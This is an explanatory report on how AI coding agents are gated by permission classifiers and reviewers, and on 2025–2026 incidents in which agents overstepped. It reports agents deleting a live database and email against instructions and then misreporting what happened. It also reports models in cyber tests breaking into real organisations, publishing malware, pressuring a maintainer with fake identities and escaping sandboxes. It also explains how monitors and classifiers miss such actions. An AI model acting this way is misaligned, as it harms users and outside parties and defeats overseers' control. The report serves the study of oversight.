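Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

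Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. However, someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The study also doesn't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

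Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common causes:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
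| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions gave the agent missing context or a correction. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can partly tell when it lacks information. Anthropic warns that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

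A user who monitors the agent has to react in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. It judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, so interrupting the agent afterwards could not have undone them.

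Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules based on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells an agent that is more useful when it stops for approval less often.

### How auto mode judges permission

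Auto mode lets routine actions through unchecked and sends riskier ones to the classifier. Like the Blocker that replaced the overseers in the Atari games, the classifier can stop an action before it takes effect, but it relies on written instructions instead of labelled examples.

As Anthropic explained in March, these instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block. The rules cover actions that destroy data or send it out, weaken security, rely on sources the agent has no reason to trust, or skip a review and affect other people's work. The classifier checks each action against them, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for.

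Anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The question "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a repair. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user never identified that job and it could have belonged to a colleague. In another case, auto mode's classifier caught an agent trying to use a role with full control of the account when someone at Anthropic had asked for read-only access to billing data.

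The classifier also needs a list of the systems that belong to the user. By default, it trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. A user can add the company's other repositories, storage and internal services to the list, which then applies to every later session.

Users cannot authorise some actions in auto mode. Since August, a category of "hard denies" has covered actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a loosely worded request can't authorise it by accident.

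When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. A needless block therefore usually takes the agent one more attempt and none of the user's time. Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### What the classifier needs to see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out what the agent writes about those actions, because an agent could describe a deletion as safe or claim that the user had already agreed to it. Anthropic also leaves out the results of the agent's searches and commands, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

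Anthropic tried other combinations on its examples of overeager actions:

| Information given to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and agent's actions | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, with the agent's explanations and the results it received | Judged overeager actions less well |
| Agent's actions only | Missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for |

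Anthropic thinks the explanations did harm because they made the record harder to read and gave the agent more room to influence the classifier's judgement. The last row shows why the classifier needs the user's words. Deleting a branch looks the same whether the user asked for it or the agent thought of it, so the classifier can only distinguish the two by checking what the user asked for.

The same problem arises when the agent passes part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so everything in them appears to have the user's permission. The classifier therefore also checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with the user's own request.

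The classifier doesn't receive the search results, so if an agent tries to cancel a numbered job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March but has since given the classifier selected facts about the environment. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work in a repository, the classifier is now told whether there is any. It also checks whether the destination of shared code is public, private or trusted, because uploading code to a team's own repository is routine but publishing it may not be.

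These additions came from a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it on examples that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the examples the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added data-handling rules at the same time, so the environment facts may not account for all of the improvement. The examples were also more malicious than anything Anthropic expects the agent to do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

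### Errors on Anthropic's own sessions

The classifier's error rates given earlier, which Anthropic published in March, come from its own employees' sessions. The classifier blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%) and let through nine of 52 overeager ones (17%). Because there were only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The 52 cases were also all ones that somebody had noticed, either because an employee refused the action at the time or because someone flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes any oversteps that nobody spotted, which may be the harder cases.

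In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. In such cases, the classifier failed to check whether the user's request covered something so drastic. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

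Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. Five out of six blocks would be needless, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.4%, because harmless actions are far more common. A person who spent five seconds approving each of the 10,000 actions would need almost 14 hours.

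Anthropic says whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the user would otherwise do. It is a large improvement for people who had turned approval off, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

Anthropic later measured how carefully people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

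The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

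The classifier and people both missed 110 of the commands, or 10.4%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers also got worse as their sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Part of the decline may be because testers who clicked through quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Either way, a person who has to approve every action is least likely to notice a dangerous one during long tasks, where agents are most useful.

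The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and might not have known what was normal there. A developer working on a live database would probably do better than 13.6%, though the study can't show how much better. The published results also don't include how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command.

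The classifier's 89% in the tester study isn't comparable with the 83% it caught in March. The March actions were overeager attempts to do what the user wanted, so the classifier had to determine how far the user's permission went. The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, which made that decision easier.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, but they also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval on because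 their work was risky, and that alone could produce a difference.

All of these figures come from the company that sells the product. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, asked for more outside confirmation after the August announcement claimed that attackers' hidden instructions had failed against auto mode.

### Ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode gave a far worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the possible damage wasn't. The requests involved deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files (Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*). The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115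 of the 142, or 81.0%. Several of the same researchers later used a similar test design in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*.

Some of those actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode treats certain kinds of action as routine. Ji and colleagues report that, among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These rates and the totals imply that 91 unauthorised actions reached the classifier and that it allowed 64 of them. The other 51 misses were actions that never reached it. Sending every action to the classifier would therefore not have solved the problem, since it misclassified most of the actions it received.

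Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the two tests used different kinds of work. Anthropic counted overeager actions from its employees' normal sessions, where a person had recognised that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately made the requests vague and put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't allowed to change. More than half of the agent's changes in their test overstepped, a rate that would be extraordinary in everyday use.

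A vague request also removes the evidence that the classifier relies on. If the user names one branch, the classifier can detect that the agent is deleting a different one. If the user asks the agent to delete "the old ones", the request fits several sets of branches, and the classifier has nothing to check the agent's choice against. Anthropic warned in its launch post that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intention was unclear or the classifier didn't know enough about the environment.

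The 81% figure is for the version of auto mode available in the spring, before Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings. Those facts might help it recognise a shared branch or unsaved work, but it can't use them to work out which of two similar branches the user meant.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

The wording of a command often doesn't reveal its effects, even when the request is clear. A command to clear out old build files follows instructions stored in the project, so it may delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another. In *"Shall We Approve?"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer that sees what a command does before deciding whether to allow it.

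The Caper system saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox with no network connection, records the changes, and gives the reviewer a short report of them. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay and the agent sees the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

They tested this on 102 pairs of tasks. The request and the command were the same in both halves of a pair, but in one half the command also destroyed a file that it had no reason to touch. Without any reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then gave the same reviewing model different amounts of information:

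| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks in which it blocked the command |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Reading more of the conversation made the reviewer more cautious, so it stopped more harmful commands but also more harmless ones. Predicting the effects reduced the harm further but did not change the number of needless blocks. Only the report of what had happened reduced both the harm and the needless blocks. Similarly, in the earlier example, one well-chosen fact let the overseer of the shared drive save files without adding any stops.

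The reviewer did better here without seeing the conversation, but that may not be true in other cases. The destroyed file was never part of the task, so a reviewer could recognise the harm without knowing exactly what the user wanted. But if a user asks an agent to delete some files and it deletes others, a reviewer can tell little from the list of deleted files without seeing the request.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode itself in the official Claude Code program, with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. On 682 more varied development tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 10.0% when Caper replaced its classifier. On the dangerous half of the paired tasks, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. The results don't show how well auto mode works with Anthropic's models, and the researchers ran each task only once. But both setups used the same agent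 and reviewing model, so the difference is good evidence that seeing a command's effects helps.

Running each command first added only about half a second when the reviewer approved the command and 1.5 seconds when it refused. The method gives an agent some room to explore, because it can try a command, learn that the result is unacceptable and continue from where it was. This works only for changes the system can undo. Caper has to keep the network closed during the trial run because a message can't be recalled once it has left the sandbox. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs.

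### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default and can usually touch only the current workspace. It must ask for approval to go further. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions based on use inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The user was therefore interrupted three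 times instead of 720, roughly the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports.

The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the company's security policy and the action's likely effects. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer is kept separate because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the need for permission as another obstacle, which is similar to Anthropic's reason.

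| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Riskier actions, with or without a sandbox | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Overeager actions it missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Harmless or user-approved actions it blocked | 0.4% of actions in ordinary work | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |

The miss rates don't show which product is safer, because OpenAI generated its cases artificially and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions. In the last row, OpenAI compared its reviewer with requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% may include dangerous requests that people approved without reading. If OpenAI's staff click through prompts as Anthropic's testers did, agreeing with them 99.1% of the time is weak evidence that the reviewer judges well. Trębacz and colleagues list tired human reviewers as a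 reason for building Auto-review, and found that a sizeable minority of their coworkers had written very broad permission rules.

The sandbox limits Codex without relying on a model's judgement. Willison prefers this kind of protection to a classifier, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, which recommends using both. But Auto-review doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox. This was still the case in October 2026, when Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests would never have reached its reviewer. A user who keeps the only copy of something valuable in the workspace would have to protect it another way.

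Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that their testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. When OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company adds fixed network rules. These allow the destinations OpenAI expects the agent to need, block others, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

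## Incidents in which agents crossed limits

OpenAI's network rules apply however the agent interprets its instructions. In most of the incidents that users and laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026, no such barrier stopped the agent, and the outcome depended heavily on the context people had given it. Sometimes they had left out a necessary fact or rule, or supplied a false one. In other cases the agent lost an instruction partway through its work, or still had it and acted against it. Better context can prevent omissions, errors and forgetting, but it can't help when an agent has the right instruction and doesn't follow it.

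### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should leave the live system alone. On the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted his company's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

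Lemkin had stated the rule in more than one way. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to show every proposed change before making it. Either the agent acted against instructions it still had, or it lost track of them during a long project.

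The agent's own explanation doesn't establish why it deleted the database. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible story about an earlier action without any record of why it acted. The agent also wrote, wrongly, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit couldn't reverse the deletion. It had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, and it made up an answer instead of saying that it didn't know. Replit restored the database, but according to SaaStr, the agent's false claims nearly prevented the recovery.

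The freeze was only a sentence in a conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce one. Applications on the platform also used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit announcement relayed by PulseAugur, so an experiment could reach real records. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit soon separated the two. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also promised a planning mode, according to Tessl. Replit later released one, in which the agent can discuss and outline work but can't change the code.

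Neither change gave the agent more context. An agent that can reach only a development database can't alter the live one, even if it loses track of a freeze on changes. Once a user gives the agent access to live data, that protection ends and the user again depends on the agent following instructions.

### An instruction lost from working memory

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's own accounts and devices. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, wrote on the social network X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued, so she ran to the computer it was using and stopped it there.

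Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

This explanation is Yue's own, but it fits the difference between the two inboxes. It doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages from her phone, which were new and should have been visible to it, unless the program held them back until the agent finished what it was doing.

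Her trial run was a sensible precaution, but it misled her because the failure appears only in long tasks. An agent that follows a rule for 50 emails may never have had to summarise anything. The software could add standing rules again after every compaction, without any effort from the user. It would be safer to let the agent read and label email but not delete it, so that losing the instruction wouldn't matter.

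### Tests with the internet left on

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking "capture-the-flag" tests, in which an agent must find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic runs these tests to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

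Anthropic told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open. The instructions also didn't name the systems in scope or limit where the agents could look for the secret. Such limits would have made the false information less dangerous.

Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It later widened the search to 481 million and announced a fourth on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agents left the exercise for different reasons:

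| Model | What led it out of the exercise | How it interpreted the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It looked for a way to its target through a public software library | Simulated | Its time ran out |
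| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the entire internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. In its runs, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems exposed login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

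The agents saw evidence that their instructions were wrong. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as a scripted part of the exercise.

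In July Anthropic concluded that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe what it had told them, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in how a model behaves). In September it withdrew that judgement, which had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. Relying on the Replit agent's confession has the same weakness.

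Anthropic checked those statements by showing each result Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies classed 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems, whereas the agent had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but classed only 31% of its evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

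False context explains why the agents began with the wrong assumption, but not why they kept it for hours while collecting evidence against it. Anthropic now attributes their persistence to reasoning biased in favour of continuing the task.

### What would have stopped them

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents after changing what the agent saw. For Opus 4.7, it compared evidence that the company was real with evidence that the agent had no permission to attack it. The figures are the share of replays:

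| What Anthropic added | Left the company alone | Only read pages or data | Went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The business record made almost no difference because Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real. Nobody had told it whether it was authorised to use the system, so it assumed that it was. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75% of cases. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, the agent admitted every time that it had none. One sentence about scope would probably have prevented the attack, and a habit of asking those follow-up questions might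 have too.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, introduced just before the agent settled on its plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still carried on in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the agent never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

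A reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Anthropic placed the reminder at different distances from the next action:

| Agent turns since the reminder | Replays in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Unlike Yue's instruction, the reminder was still in the agent's record after three turns, but a few of the agent's own actions had been enough to weaken its effect. An overseer who states the scope once, at the start of a run of more than a thousand actions, may therefore get much less protection than these figures suggest. However, Anthropic started the replays in the middle of an attack, and a rule stated at the outset might have kept the agent from starting the attack.

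Compaction also affected Mythos 5. Anthropic stopped at many points in the record and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second, although the agent was on the real internet throughout.

The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, so the model might also have continued indefinitely.

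Permission to give up had a much larger effect. Anthropic added a line saying that the agent could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the internal model then abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. An overseer usually knows that an unfinished test is better than a break-in, but an agent trained to finish its work may not act on this unless someone tells it so and gives it a way to stop.

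### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It too had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cyberattack exercises with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

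| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. For example, an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions that crossed limits came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing a single line of activity.

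In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the instructions named the networks in and out of scope but didn't cover how agents could use the public internet. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or using the open internet connection as they did, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended limits.

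Correcting the prompt would not have prevented every incident, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes extracts from the agent's reasoning that resemble those of Opus 4.7. The agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", meaning the site hosting the project, but still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

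AISI did not monitor the runs in real time. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it shut down every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July.

### When the agent has the instruction

Anthropic suggested in July that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated the scope. It later built simulated exercises in which the only solution was outside the stated scope, and counted how often models took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. It also counted attempts to escape a sandbox in a separate set of programming tasks.

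| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Judging by the first column, scope alone would not reliably have kept Mythos 5 within limits. The newer models did better, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a harmful action in almost a third of runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another model ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a harmful action, it had also stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It would be dangerous for an agent to reach the same conclusion about a real system.

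An incident at OpenAI also suggests that existing boundaries can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later tested its own models in a simplified simulation of that attack. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that a model that learns to cheat in training may become more likely to cross limits.

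Anthropic traced part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a choice about how often an agent should stop. It had prepared training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and a second version without them but with penalties for needless clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it.

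Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. It trained a copy on a wider range of them, and the copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model averaged 4.1. The comparison doesn't show how much the penalty for questions contributed, but the company had tried to make an agent less tiresome to work with and had chosen the version that was less willing to stop when it should.

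### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) requires every cyber test to state which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. It also requires testers to phrase limits as instructions. If someone misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies, so an agent that finds an open connection can recognise it as a limit.

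Testers must also confirm beforehand that the environment is sealed and that the agent can solve the task. AISI has added similar checks on its tasks. It will use finer-grained limits on network access and require a reason for any internet connection, because it no longer wants containment to depend on the agent restraining itself.

Both organisations are also adding monitors that can block an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's new monitor ends the run and alerts a person when an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and in later tests it reliably caught the behaviour from the summer. Auto mode, which was not running during the incidents, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The internal model's attack looked much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. A reviewer such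 as auto mode therefore needs an accurate account of the scope as much as the agent does, and Anthropic now tells testers to give the reviewer one.

A second monitor, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. Auto mode already withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason.

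Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests and some of its riskier training while it made these changes. It had resumed the tests and most of the training by the end of August. It has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks into all four incidents. AISI also plans to have METR review its runs.
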